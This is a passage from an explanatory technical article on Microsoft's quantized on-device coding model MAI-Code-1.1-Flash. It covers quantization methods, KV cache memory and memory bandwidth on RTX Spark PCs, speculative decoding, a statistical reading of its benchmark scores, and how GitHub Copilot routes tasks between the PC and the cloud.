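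Chen and colleagues combine the choice of bit widths with pruning, which removes whole experts. Very low precision damages some experts so badly that it can be better to drop them and use more precise ones in their place. The method also addresses routing drift, in which a compressed model sends tokens to different experts than the original did. It compensates for the quantization errors instead of retraining the gates directly, because retraining can make the drift worse and improvements on the calibration text may not carry over to real tasks.

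None of this fully solves the problem of changing workloads. *Dynamic Expert Quantization* argues that fixing each expert's precision in advance can waste memory on experts a particular user hardly needs and compress the heavily used ones too much. A single 53 GB download with fixed precision has this weakness unless the software running it can swap in more precise copies of the experts in use.

### Compression after training or during it

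Most of the methods so far are forms of post-training quantization. Developers compress a finished model, sometimes with calibration but without training it again. This takes relatively little compute, and outsiders can do it to any model whose weights they can download.

The alternative is quantization-aware training. While the model trains, the software rounds the weights before each calculation but also keeps a more precise copy. It measures the rounded model's mistakes and applies the corrections to the precise copy. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work well after rounding. In the earlier example, the model can learn to compensate for two of its weights now being the same.

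Quantization-aware training takes far more computing power, but *MC#* reports that it preserves the quality of low-bit models better than post-training quantization alone, and that adding some fine-tuning after post-training quantization also helps. The MiMo developers used quantization-aware training for their 4-bit experts and describe the result as nearly lossless. MiniMax used it for both the experts and attention. Thinking Machines Lab writes about a more radical method, doing the training calculations themselves in 4 bits, mainly to make training faster and cheaper.

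Microsoft's October 7 update does not specify which approach the company used, but the available evidence suggests post-training quantization. The August model card describes several stages of training and does not mention quantization in any of them. Vijayan also emphasizes calibration, which is a standard part of post-training quantization. The dates are consistent with this as well, since Microsoft finished training the model in August and announced the 53 GB version in October, which left enough time for compression and perhaps a little fine-tuning.

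Microsoft therefore probably used post-training quantization, though some extra training would have been worthwhile at an average as low as about 3 bits. If Microsoft skipped that training, a later release could add it to improve the model's quality without increasing the download size.

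## Memory and speed on a 128 GB PC

The 53 GB of compressed weights would only just fit on a PC with 64 GB of memory. Microsoft recommends more than 120 GB because other things need memory too. Vijayan writes that the KV cache and the runtime (the program that runs the model) must also fit in the memory available to the model. On a PC with unified memory, Windows, the code editor, the browser and whatever the developer is building all share the same memory.

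### How much memory the KV cache needs

To take account of earlier tokens, each attention layer uses two lists of numbers for every one of them: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. These lists don't change once the layer has computed them, so the runtime stores them. The store is the KV cache, and it grows with every token:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

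The 2 is for keys and values. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and the head size is the length of each list.

Microsoft has not published these dimensions for the coding model, so this estimate assumes 42 layers, as in its 159-billion-parameter relative, and three values common in large models: 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128, and 2 bytes per number. Each token would then take up 2 × 42 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 172,032 bytes.

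The real figure could be much lower. The MAI-Thinking-1 design requires the number of layers to be a multiple of six, possibly because the layers follow a repeating pattern in which five use only recent text and the sixth uses all of it, as in Google's Gemma 3 models. With that pattern, only 7 of the 42 layers would have to keep the whole text in memory.

| Assumption | Per token | 120K tokens | 256K tokens | Weights plus 256K cache |
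|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 layers keep the whole text | 172 KB | 20.6 GB | 45.1 GB | 98 GB |
| 7 of the 42 layers do | 29 KB | 3.4 GB | 7.5 GB | 61 GB |

Microsoft's general remarks about local models vary just as widely. The Executive Brief's *Microsoft's Dev Box Challenges Cloud AI Pricing with 128GB Memory* quotes a figure of 40 to 50 GB per 100,000 tokens from Microsoft's Pavan Davuluri, who was discussing models with about 100 billion parameters. At that rate, a full 256K window would need at least 105 GB and would not fit in 128 GB of memory alongside this model. Yet when Microsoft (2026) introduced the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box in June, it promised models of more than 120 billion parameters with a million tokens of context in the same amount of memory, which would require a far more compact cache.

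The Copilot app also leaves some memory unused. *Using GitHub Copilot with a (free) local LLM* (mniehaus, 2026) describes setting up the model on a virtual machine with 128 GB of RAM. It reports that the app found 102 GB available and limited itself to 80% of that, or about 82 GB. But 102 GB is already about 80% of 128 GB, so mniehaus may have counted the same reduction twice, and the real limit may be 102 GB.

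If so, the larger estimate of 98 GB just fits. That is 80% of about 123 GB, which is close to Microsoft's "more than 120GB". The match could be a coincidence, since so much of the estimate is guesswork, but it suggests that the recommendation may cover the full context window and leave a fifth of the memory for everything else. A 96 GB PC with the same limit would have about 24 GB left after loading the weights. On the larger estimate, that is enough for roughly 138,000 tokens, less whatever the runtime needs.

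The larger estimate also fits what happened to El Bruno, whose four graphics cards had 64 GB between them. The weights left about 12 GB, far less than the 45 GB cache needed. El Bruno suggests starting with 32,768 tokens, which would need a 5.6 GB cache, though that might have failed too because a runtime has to divide the model among four separate memories. Anyone with the model installed can check the figure, because VS Code's documentation says the model's details page shows the estimated memory for each context size. Dividing the difference in memory between two sizes by the difference in tokens gives the memory needed per token.

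### The RTX Spark chip

Nvidia makes two versions of RTX Spark. According to its specification page, the larger has a 20-core main processor, a graphics processor with 6,144 cores and up to 128 GB of memory. The smaller has an 18-core main processor, a graphics processor with 5,120 cores and at most 64 GB of memory, which is too little for this model. Both draw between 45 and 80 watts, so they can go into laptops.

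The memory is unified, so the graphics processor can use most of it, up to 112 GB on the Dev Box according to Wccftech. But the memory is slower than a gaming card's.

Press reports give two different speeds for the PC's memory. StorageReview lists a memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second and a separate 600 GB per second link between the main processor and the graphics processor, while Wccftech's launch coverage gave 600 GB per second as the speed of the memory itself. The lower figure is the right one for estimating how fast a model generates text, because the weights have to be read from the memory chips before they can travel over any link. It is also close to the 273 GB per second that Nvidia lists for the DGX Spark, its small Linux computer for AI developers, which Nvidia says is based on the same system. Apple's M4 Max, which also comes with up to 128 GB of unified memory, has a bandwidth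 of 546 GB per second, according to The Decoder.

RTX Spark is much stronger in arithmetic. Nvidia advertises one petaflop, a million billion operations per second, for calculations with 4-bit numbers. The Decoder points out that this figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some multiplications because the weights are zero, so ordinary models get less. Microsoft's weights average about 3 bits, a format the chip doesn't multiply directly, so the runtime presumably expands them first. Vijayan says low-bit formats make a model more responsive only with efficient kernels, the routines that run on the graphics processor.

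### Why memory bandwidth limits writing speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the graphics processor has to fetch the active weights from memory. If all 5 billion average 3.1 bits, that comes to:

5 billion × 3.1 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.94 GB per token

300 GB per second ÷ 1.94 GB ≈ 155 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes hardly any time by comparison. At about 10 billion operations per token, generating 155 tokens per second takes 1.55 trillion operations per second, less than 0.2% of the advertised petaflop. Doubling the chip's computing power without changing its memory would therefore not make the model generate tokens any faster.

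Microsoft measured a median of 51.12 tokens per second on RTX Spark, with 120K tokens of input already in the context. This is a third of the simple ceiling, but that ceiling is too high for two reasons.

First, the active weights are probably stored at higher precision than the average weight, because experts make up a smaller share of the active weights than of the whole model. If the model runs 8 of 512 experts, only about 2.1 billion of its 5 billion active weights belong to experts. Storing the other 2.9 billion or so at 8 bits would nearly double the data the chip has to fetch for each token.

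The KV cache is the other omission. Attention has to read the stored keys and values again for each new token, and at 120K tokens there are a lot of them. Adding these costs one by one, with the cache sizes from above, gives:

| What the chip reads for each token | GB | Ceiling at 300 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion weights at 3.1 bits | 1.9 | 155 tokens per second |
| The same, with non-expert weights at 8 bits | 3.7 | 82 |
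| Plus a 120K cache kept by 7 of 42 layers | 7.1 | 42 |
| Plus a 120K cache kept by all 42 layers | 24.3 | 12 |

Real speeds would be lower than these because no runtime uses the full bandwidth. Yet Microsoft's result is higher than the limits in the last two rows, so either the assumptions are too pessimistic or the model generates more than one token per pass through memory, as speculative decoding allows. The second is likely, because Vijayan introduces the work as a combination of low-bit quantization and speculative decoding.

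Even so, the last row is hard to reconcile with 51 tokens per second. If no bandwidth were wasted, each pass would still have to produce more than four tokens on average. At that speed, the model seems to read a small cache, but the memory recommendation fits a large one. Both could be true if the runtime reserves space for the whole text in every layer but most layers read only the recent part.

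At 51 tokens per second, the PC generates text faster than most people read, but an agent's task takes more tokens than a chat reply. If the PC used as many tokens as the cloud version does on average, it would spend about 2.8 minutes generating text for a SWE-Bench Verified task and 5.5 minutes for a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, not counting the time to read files or run tests.

### Speculative decoding

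Since fetching the weights takes so much longer than calculating with them, it makes sense to use each fetch for several tokens. A data centre does this by processing many customers' requests together. A PC usually has one user, but it can guess that user's next few tokens and check them together. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, describes the method as drafting and verifying. In detail:

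1. A small, fast draft component guesses the next few tokens, say three.
2. The main model processes all three guesses in a single pass and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.
3. The runtime compares the two from left to right and keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch.
4. At the mismatch, it uses the main model's own choice. If all three guesses were right, the same pass supplies a fourth token.
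5. The draft component starts again from there.

Suppose the model is writing a Python loop and the draft component predicts "range", "(" and "n". The main model predicts the same first two tokens but has "len" in place of "n". The runtime keeps "range", "(" and "len", so one pass produces three tokens. Because the main model checks every token, the output keeps that model's behaviour, and a wrong prediction from the draft component only wastes a little time.

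The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each has an 80% chance given that the ones before it were right, a pass with three guesses produces on average:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95 tokens

In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, checking three guesses requires no additional weights. As long as memory is the bottleneck, the model writes nearly 2.95 times as fast, with drafting time accounting for the difference. Finn (2026), in *The economics of speculative decoding*, calls this a riskless bet, but explains that it carries a risk in a mixture-of-experts model, because each guessed token goes to its own experts and the chip has to fetch those too, even for guesses that turn out wrong.

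In this model, a normal pass uses 8 experts in each mixture layer. A pass with three guesses processes four tokens, which would need about 31 different experts if the gate chose evenly and independently. Under the earlier assumptions, the pass would then read about 3.0 GB of expert weights instead of 0.8 GB, plus the same 2.9 GB of other weights. Total reading would rise by a factor of 1.6, reducing the gain from 2.95 to about 1.8. In practice, neighbouring tokens often share experts, which would make the increase smaller.

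A long context reduces the penalty too, because the model can read the cache once for all the guesses. With the smaller 120K cache, the same calculation raises the ceiling from 42 to about 95 tokens per second. Microsoft's figure of 51 is well below that, which leaves room for a lower success rate and some wasted bandwidth.

Users of the DGX Spark have reported gains consistent with this. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *DFlash Gemma4-31B-it on Spark is here*, reports a speed-up of about 2.5 times for a dense model with 31 billion parameters. Another, *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, covers a mixture-of-experts model with 310 billion parameters on two linked machines. The model wrote 22.3 tokens per second without guessing. With guessing, it wrote 27.6 for prose, 45.4 for code and 66.9 for JSON, a data format whose rigid structure makes it easy to predict.

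Code generation doubled in speed there, which is encouraging for a coding model. Tool requests are often as rigidly structured as JSON, but the model's reasoning is closer to prose. In a third thread, *DFlash LLM for DGX Spark*, a user of a small mixture-of-experts model got more than 70 tokens per second on a simple web page but 31 on a benchmark with longer texts, and expected speculative decoding to slow such work down. Speculative decoding is therefore a plausible part of Microsoft's result, but its benefit will vary by task, and a median doesn't show that variation.

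### Reading the prompt

Before the model can write, it has to process the text that the harness sends. Processing a token is much faster than writing one because all the tokens in the text are known in advance, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for hundreds of them. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) measured the difference with a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, an older gaming card. The card read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second and wrote at 44.

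Arithmetic speed matters in this phase. At 10 billion operations per token, 120,000 tokens need 1.2 quadrillion operations, which RTX Spark could in theory finish in a little over a second. Real runs take far longer because the advertised peak speed applies to sparse calculations with 4-bit numbers, and because attention adds a lot of work when the text is long.

Microsoft's figure of 51.12 tokens per second measures writing speed and excludes the wait before the first token. The closest guide to that wait is a test of another model on the GB10, the DGX Spark's chip. *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10* (Anand, 2026) reports 9.7 seconds for a 32K-token prompt after several days of tuning. At that rate, 120,000 tokens would take about 36 seconds, and probably more because the work per token grows with the length of the text. For a model somewhat larger than Microsoft's,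 RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) reports a prompt-processing speed of about 4,100 tokens per second at a 128K context, or roughly half a minute for the whole text.

An agent should rarely have to wait that long more than once. The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, but if the beginning is unchanged, the runtime can keep its KV cache and process only the new text. At Anand's rate, 2,000 tokens of test results would take less than a second. If the harness edits or shortens earlier text, the runtime must recompute every key and value after the change.

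The model probably also spent part of El Bruno's 95-second wait for a greeting processing the prompt. Copilot sends its own instructions and tool descriptions even with a one-word message, and El Bruno's older graphics cards had to use a cache in ordinary RAM.

### The software that runs the model

The model runs on llama.cpp, although the Copilot app lists it under "Windows ML", Microsoft's framework for running AI models on PCs. Microsoft added experimental llama.cpp support to Windows ML on October 7, according to *AI Development on Windows* (Tarnouskaya, 2026). Microsoft and Nvidia also added several forms of speculative decoding to llama.cpp, as well as support for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format.

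Users have to install llama.cpp themselves, and getting it to use the graphics card properly can take some effort. The build that mniehaus installed with Windows' package manager lacked the files for CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its graphics processors, so mniehaus copied them in by hand. Before that, the Copilot app would not run the model on Windows Server 2025, so mniehaus spent three hours moving the graphics card to a virtual machine.

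Visual Studio Code can also run the model locally, which GitHub's October 28 release notes had left unclear. Its documentation describes an experimental feature for on-device models, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is the only one available so far. The feature requires llama.cpp build b11658 or later and about 55 GB of free disk space. Users can see the licence before downloading the 52.8 GB of files from Microsoft's Azure ML registry. The editor stores the files where Copilot CLI can also use them. Loading the model takes up to a few minutes.

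### Which machines qualify

To run the model locally, Visual Studio Code requires an Nvidia graphics processor with at least 96 GB of memory, and unified memory counts. Among the new PCs, this means RTX Spark machines with 128 GB, such as the top configuration of the Surface Laptop Ultra and the Dev Box. A workstation with a 96 GB professional card should also qualify. The Copilot app seems to be less strict. It offered the model to mniehaus, whose RTX 5060 Ti has at most 16 GB of its own, and El Bruno ran the model on four cards with a total of 64 GB.

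Reviewers have tested the RTX Spark chip, but the only speed figure published so far for this model on the chip appears to be Microsoft's. Chiappetta (2026) published results in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* on October 15, about two weeks before Microsoft's deadline for local access in Copilot. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* found local AI to be a strength of the machine and gaming a weakness.

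Results for similar models at least make 51 tokens per second believable. *Pushing Qwen3.5-122B from 28.3 to 51 tok per second* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) describes a recipe that reached almost the same speed on a single DGX Spark by combining 4-bit weights with speculative decoding and other changes. That model has 10 billion active parameters, twice as many as Microsoft's. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* lists 68.8 tokens per second for a model with 180 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on a 128 GB PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip. These speeds are hard to compare directly with Microsoft's because long contexts slow output, and a 120K input is a demanding test.

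The AMD machine has as much memory as the largest RTX Spark PCs, and the M5 Ultra has twice as much, but neither has the Nvidia graphics processor that Visual Studio Code requires.

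## How well it writes code, in the cloud and on the PC

In Microsoft's published scores on two public benchmarks, the on-device version did slightly worse than the cloud version on SWE-Bench Verified and slightly better on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The scores are good evidence that compression did not badly damage the model, but they can't show whether it made the model slightly worse.

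### What the benchmarks ask a model to do

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub and a developer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

The marking is automatic, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Hidden tests check that the change fixes the problem without breaking what already worked, as in MAI-Thinking-1's training tasks. The model gets credit for the task only if it passes every test.

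Terminal-Bench covers command-line work such as system administration, compiling software and debugging. In one example from Vals AI, a company that tests models, the agent has to train a fastText model, a simple text classifier. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests to check the result. The agent works in an isolated container and scores either 0 or 1 on each task, according to EvalScope's *Terminal-Bench-2.1*, the documentation of a testing tool.

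The Terminal-Bench (2026) team released version 2.1 in May to fix 28 of the 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of problem: outside software had changed since the team wrote the task, limits were too tight for valid solutions to finish, or the instructions did not match the tests.

### The cloud version's scores

For the August release, Microsoft compared the model with its predecessor and two small models from other companies, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. These are the results in Microsoft's model card:

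| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Tokens per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 72.6% | 8,600 | 62.9% | 17,000 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 71.6% | 10,800 | 51.7% | 14,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 20,900 | 49.4% | 25,500 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 9,400 | 60.7% | 21,900 |

Microsoft ran all four models in the same harness with the same settings, which makes the comparison consistent. But Microsoft also trained its own models in that harness, so they may have had an advantage. The results are most useful to someone choosing a model inside Copilot.

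Version 1.1 solved only five more of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified than the previous version, but ten more of the 89 in Terminal-Bench. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 51.7% to 62.9%, a gain of 11.2 percentage points. Microsoft reports this as a 22% improvement, which is the relative increase. The company also claims a 15% improvement on .NET tasks, but does not name the test. SWE-Bench Verified can't be used to check this claim because all its tasks are in Python.

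The card also has results for building web applications. On Microsoft's internal test, version 1.1 scored 74.1% working from text and 42.1% working from a screenshot, against 58.3% and 39.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Haiku scored only 11.5% and 10.0%, while using at least three times as many tokens as Microsoft's model. Scores that low may mean Haiku had trouble with the set-up. On Vision2Web Level 3, the hardest of the three tests, Haiku came first with 13.7%, ahead of version 1.1 with 11.5%. Microsoft's October claim about the on-device version covers only SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so it doesn't show how well the compressed model handles web design or images.

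### Does it use 25% fewer tokens?

Microsoft says version 1.1 uses 25% fewer tokens than version 1 to complete a task in Copilot. It used 20% fewer on SWE-Bench Verified but 20% more on Terminal-Bench. One average task from each benchmark would take a combined 25,600 tokens with version 1.1 and 25,000 with version 1. The 25% figure may come from real use in Copilot, where the mix of work is different, but Microsoft has not published the data behind it.

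The extra tokens on Terminal-Bench seem to have been worthwhile, since version 1.1 solved more tasks. If the averages cover failed attempts as well as successful ones, it used about 27,000 tokens for every task it solved (17,000 ÷ 0.629), almost the same as version 1, which used about 27,500. On SWE-Bench Verified, the same calculation gives 11,800 tokens per solved task, down from 15,100.

These comparisons also depend on which measurement of version 1 is used. Version 1 averaged 21,600 tokens on Terminal-Bench 2 in Microsoft's June model card, but 14,200 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in August. The new model's 17,000 tokens would be a reduction from the June figure. Repairs to the benchmark may explain part of the drop in version 1's average, though it is odd that Haiku's average hardly changed.

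### The on-device version's scores

Microsoft's October 7 update describes the on-device version's performance as "comparable" to that of the full-precision model and gives no numbers. The scores come from the post by Nikoletich and Schaefer on the same day, as 송 reported them:

| Benchmark | Cloud version | On-device version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (500 tasks) | 72.6% (363 solved) | 70.8% (354 solved) | −1.8 points |
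| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 62.9% (56 solved) | 66.3% (59 solved) | +3.4 points |

The headline of 송's article highlighted the second row, in which the on-device version did beat the cloud version, but by only three tasks. Over both benchmarks, the cloud version solved 419 tasks and the on-device version solved 413.

Microsoft tested the on-device version on October 5, with llama.cpp on a Windows PC and with speculative decoding switched on. The weights averaged about 3.3 bits, so the 53 GB file size is probably in binary units. Peak memory use with the full 256K context was 75.5 GB, which leaves a 128 GB machine with a fair amount of room. (송 also gives the model 6.8 billion active parameters, where the August card has 5 billion. The two figures may count different components.)

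### How much of the difference is chance

A benchmark score would change somewhat if Microsoft ran the test again or used a different set of similar tasks. The standard error estimates how much. If each task counts as an independent pass or fail, the formula is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. The on-device version's standard error on SWE-Bench Verified is √(0.708 × 0.292 ÷ 500), or about 2.0 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, which has far fewer tasks, it is about 5.0 points.

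The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both could be off:

standard error of the difference = √(first error² + second error²)

This gives standard errors of 2.8 points for SWE-Bench Verified and 7.2 for Terminal-Bench. The gaps between the two versions are 0.6 and 0.5 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance. Within two standard errors, the true effect of compression on SWE-Bench Verified could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 4. On Terminal-Bench, the range runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17, though a gain that large would be surprising.

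The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty here because both versions attempted the same tasks, and only tasks that one solved and the other failed can show which is better. On Terminal-Bench, the clearest possible result would be that there were just three such tasks and the on-device version solved all three. Even that would be weak evidence, because if the versions were equally good, one or the other would still win all three one time in four.

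The nine-task deficit on SWE-Bench Verified would be statistically significant if the two versions had different results on fewer than about 18 tasks. They probably differed on more. Haiku's score on this benchmark rose from 66.6% to 69.8% between Microsoft's June and August tests, so at least 16 tasks changed from fail to pass without any compression. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the results for each task.

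Microsoft could also run the tests several times. Every Terminal-Bench score it published in August and October corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 89, which suggests that it ran each model only once. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 87.4% with a margin of 1.8 points, while the formula above would give 3.5. The margin is probably smaller because the score is an average over repeated runs and the margin covers only the variation between runs on these particular tasks.

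The August results look less decisive by the same standard. Version 1.1's gain of 11.2 points on Terminal-Bench is about 1.5 standard errors. The gain is probably real, since Microsoft had concentrated on command-line work, but its size is very uncertain. On SWE-Bench Verified, version 1.1's lead of 3.4 points over GPT-5.4 mini is only 1.2 standard errors. In October, Microsoft tested one other local model, the older GPT OSS 120B, and the gaps of about 39 and 43 points are much too large to be due to chance.

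### How a compressed model can beat the original

The smaller file can score higher, even though compression discards information, because a benchmark records only whether an attempt passed, and many tasks could go either way. Models usually choose their next token partly at random, so an agent may open the right file early in one attempt and look in the wrong place in the next. Rounding the weights also changes some of these choices. The changes do harm on average, but they may help the agent on any particular task.

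If compression really lowers the pass rate on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench by 2 points, and the standard error is 7.2 points, the compressed version would still score higher than the original in more than a third of tests. It could therefore win by three tasks and still be a slightly weaker model.

The two tests may also have differed in more than the weights. The cloud scores in the October comparison are identical to those from August, so Microsoft seems to have compared a new test of the on-device version with a two-month-old test of the cloud version. If GitHub improved the harness between the tests, the on-device version would have benefited. The August announcement mentions Copilot CLI, but the model card describes a harness based on Visual Studio Code, so it is also unclear which harness Microsoft used for Terminal-Bench that month.

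The choice of harness can change a score by much more than 3 points. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that switching from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered a model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the agents had mostly been running out of time.

Time limits could affect a PC more than a data centre. 송 gives prompt-processing speeds of 923.5 tokens per second with a 64K context and 769.8 with 128K. At the lower speed, the PC needs about 2.6 minutes to read 120,000 tokens from scratch, several times longer than the half-minute or so suggested by tests of other models on similar hardware. If Microsoft kept the standard limits, the on-device version did well despite being slower. If it extended them, the two Terminal-Bench scores are not directly comparable.

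### Faults in the benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-Bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers filter an older benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and reviewers had found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests depend on details missing from the task description. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't include. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

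Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%, so 72.6% is closer to the practical maximum than it would be if every task were sound. Good models are also harder to tell apart when their scores are near that maximum.

OpenAI's other objection was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. The tasks come from popular public code, and the fixes are public too. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

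Microsoft's model could well have the same problem. Its training data includes public GitHub code up to June 2025, long after developers had fixed the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. The August card also lists "SWE-Bench variants" among the data for later training. These may be separate tasks built in the same way, which would be legitimate to train on, but the card does not define the term or describe any check for overlap with the test.

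Faulty tests affect the comparison between the cloud and on-device versions less, because both were run on the same tests. Contamination is a bigger concern, because a model may reproduce a fix from its training data instead of working it out, and compression may affect recall and problem-solving differently. If many of the solved tasks were partly in the training data, the 1.8-point drop could understate the loss on a company's private code.

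OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken as well. Microsoft's first coding model scored 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro in June, against 35.2% for Haiku, but the August card gives no result for version 1.1.

Terminal-Bench is more reliable, since *Benchmarks as Software* describes the faults in version 2.0 and how they were repaired. The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which dropped tasks that had become too easy and fixed 19 others. Version 2.1 can still be used to check whether compression damaged this model, but a score of 63% or 66% is no longer near the top.

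### What happened when developers used it

Microsoft also reports that in real use of the cloud version, code survival rose by 4% and return visits by 9% compared with version 1. The company did not define either term in its announcement.

The definitions are probably those in Xu (2026), *MAI-Code-1-Flash*, a July post about the first model. Xu measures the share of generated code that remains after ten minutes of active editing, and separately the share that remains when the developer commits the work (saves it to the project's history). Xu measures repeat use by how many people come back within two or four days.

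If Microsoft used the ten-minute measure again, a 4% rise is fairly large compared with the differences between models. Xu found that code from Haiku survived 2% less often than code from Microsoft's first model, while code from Kimi K2.7 Code, a larger model that generated 94% more tokens per turn, survived 4% more often. In that case, version 1.1 would have matched Kimi's advantage without using more tokens. But Microsoft did not say whether it meant 4% or 4 percentage points, how many people it counted, or how much the figure normally varies.

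Code survival is useful because it covers real projects, including private ones that no model saw in training, but it is only a rough sign of quality. Developers may keep code with a bug they haven't noticed, or rework a good first draft. Xu's survival figures also come from people who chose their own model, and someone who picks a small, fast model may give it easier work.

To deal with this, Xu also reports an experiment in which Copilot's automatic selection assigned the models. People who got Haiku were 11% less likely to return within two days than people who got Microsoft's first model, and 37% less likely within four days. Haiku also used 11% more tokens in total than Microsoft's model in this everyday use, a much smaller gap than on SWE-Bench Verified, where it used roughly twice as many or more.

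It is unclear whether the 9% rise in return visits for version 1.1 came from a similar experiment. Even if it did, better code may not be the main reason, because version 1.1 also cost a quarter as much as version 1, produced text 25% faster and accepted images. Users of the on-device version could return more or less often than cloud users even if the code were equally good, because that version has no charge per token but may take minutes to process a long prompt.

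### Tests by other people

Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published benchmark scores for the on-device version. El Bruno and mniehaus, the two users who have described running it, wrote mainly about getting it to start. 송 reports that Microsoft advises judging a quantized model by how often it completes tasks.

A developer with a suitable PC could do this by giving both versions the same twenty or so finished tasks from a private project, several times each. The test could show whether the on-device version often sends malformed tool requests or struggles with a language the project depends on. Those failures are the most likely to make it unusable for a particular team, and they could easily go unnoticed in an average over Python bug fixes. The test would be too small to reveal a loss of 2 points, which would take about 4,000 tasks per version by the formula above.

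## How GitHub Copilot chooses between the PC and the cloud

On October 7, Microsoft promised that Copilot's router would soon decide automatically whether to run a task on the PC or in the cloud. GitHub has explained fairly well how Copilot chooses among cloud models, but has said much less about how it would choose a local one. In both published accounts of people running the on-device version, the users had set it up and selected it by hand.

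| What Copilot does | Status |
|---|---|
| Auto picks one model for each request | In use since earlier in 2026 |
| HydraFusion combines several models on one task | In use since about September 2026, as a research preview |
| The developer picks the on-device version by hand | In use by early November |
| Auto picks between the PC and the cloud | Promised for the end of October |
| HydraFusion includes local models | Part of GitHub's stated strategy, without a date |

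Nikoletich and Schaefer gave the end-of-October date and named RTX Spark PCs as the intended machines. GitHub's (2026) October 28 release notes for the Copilot app have no heading about local and cloud routing, and neither do its Visual Studio Code notes from the same day, so it is unclear whether the feature has been released.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer with a 128 GB RTX Spark laptop asks Copilot to rename a function throughout a project and update the tests. If automatic routing works as Microsoft described it, this is roughly what happens:

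1. Copilot puts together the prompt, which contains the request, its own instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far.
2. Auto, the automatic model selection, assesses the request. GitHub describes it as "balancing task intent and model health". Model health presumably means whether a model is available and responding normally.
3. Auto picks a model. On this laptop the on-device version is one of the candidates, and a routine rename would be a good task for it.
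4. The model works through the task while Copilot opens files and runs tests for it.
5. The developer sends another message, and Auto can choose again.

GitHub has not explained how Auto would judge whether a task is easy enough for the PC. The closest guide is HydraFusion, which scores a request on how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it needs. A router for a PC would ideally also check whether the model is already loaded, how much memory is free and whether the laptop is running on battery power.

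According to 송, Auto considers the task's context and the state of the cache when it decides whether to use the local model in a session with several turns. The cache matters because one model can't use another model's KV cache. If Auto moves a session from the cloud to the PC after it has reached 64K tokens, the PC has to read all of them, which takes about 71 seconds at Microsoft's measured speed of 923.5 tokens per second. If the session had been on the PC all along, reading another 2,000 tokens of test results would take about two seconds.

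Writing speed is less of a concern. IT之家's *微软宣布Copilot混合推理架构* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, gives 40 to 63 tokens per second on the Surface Laptop Ultra for prompts of between 2K and 256K tokens. A long session slows the writing somewhat, but a badly timed switch can add a minute or more before the first word appears. A sensible router would therefore leave most sessions where they started, even if an easy request came up halfway through a hard one. The PC's share of the work may depend largely on which requests developers start their sessions with.

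It is also unclear what Auto would do if the local model produced a poor result. The developer can reject the changes and send the request to a cloud model. HydraFusion can do something like this automatically, but GitHub has only described it doing so with cloud models.

### HydraFusion's three workflows

HydraFusion appears in Copilot's model menu as a single model, but it can use several models in the same turn, whereas Auto chooses one per request. A September 30 notice from GitHub (2026) describes three workflows.

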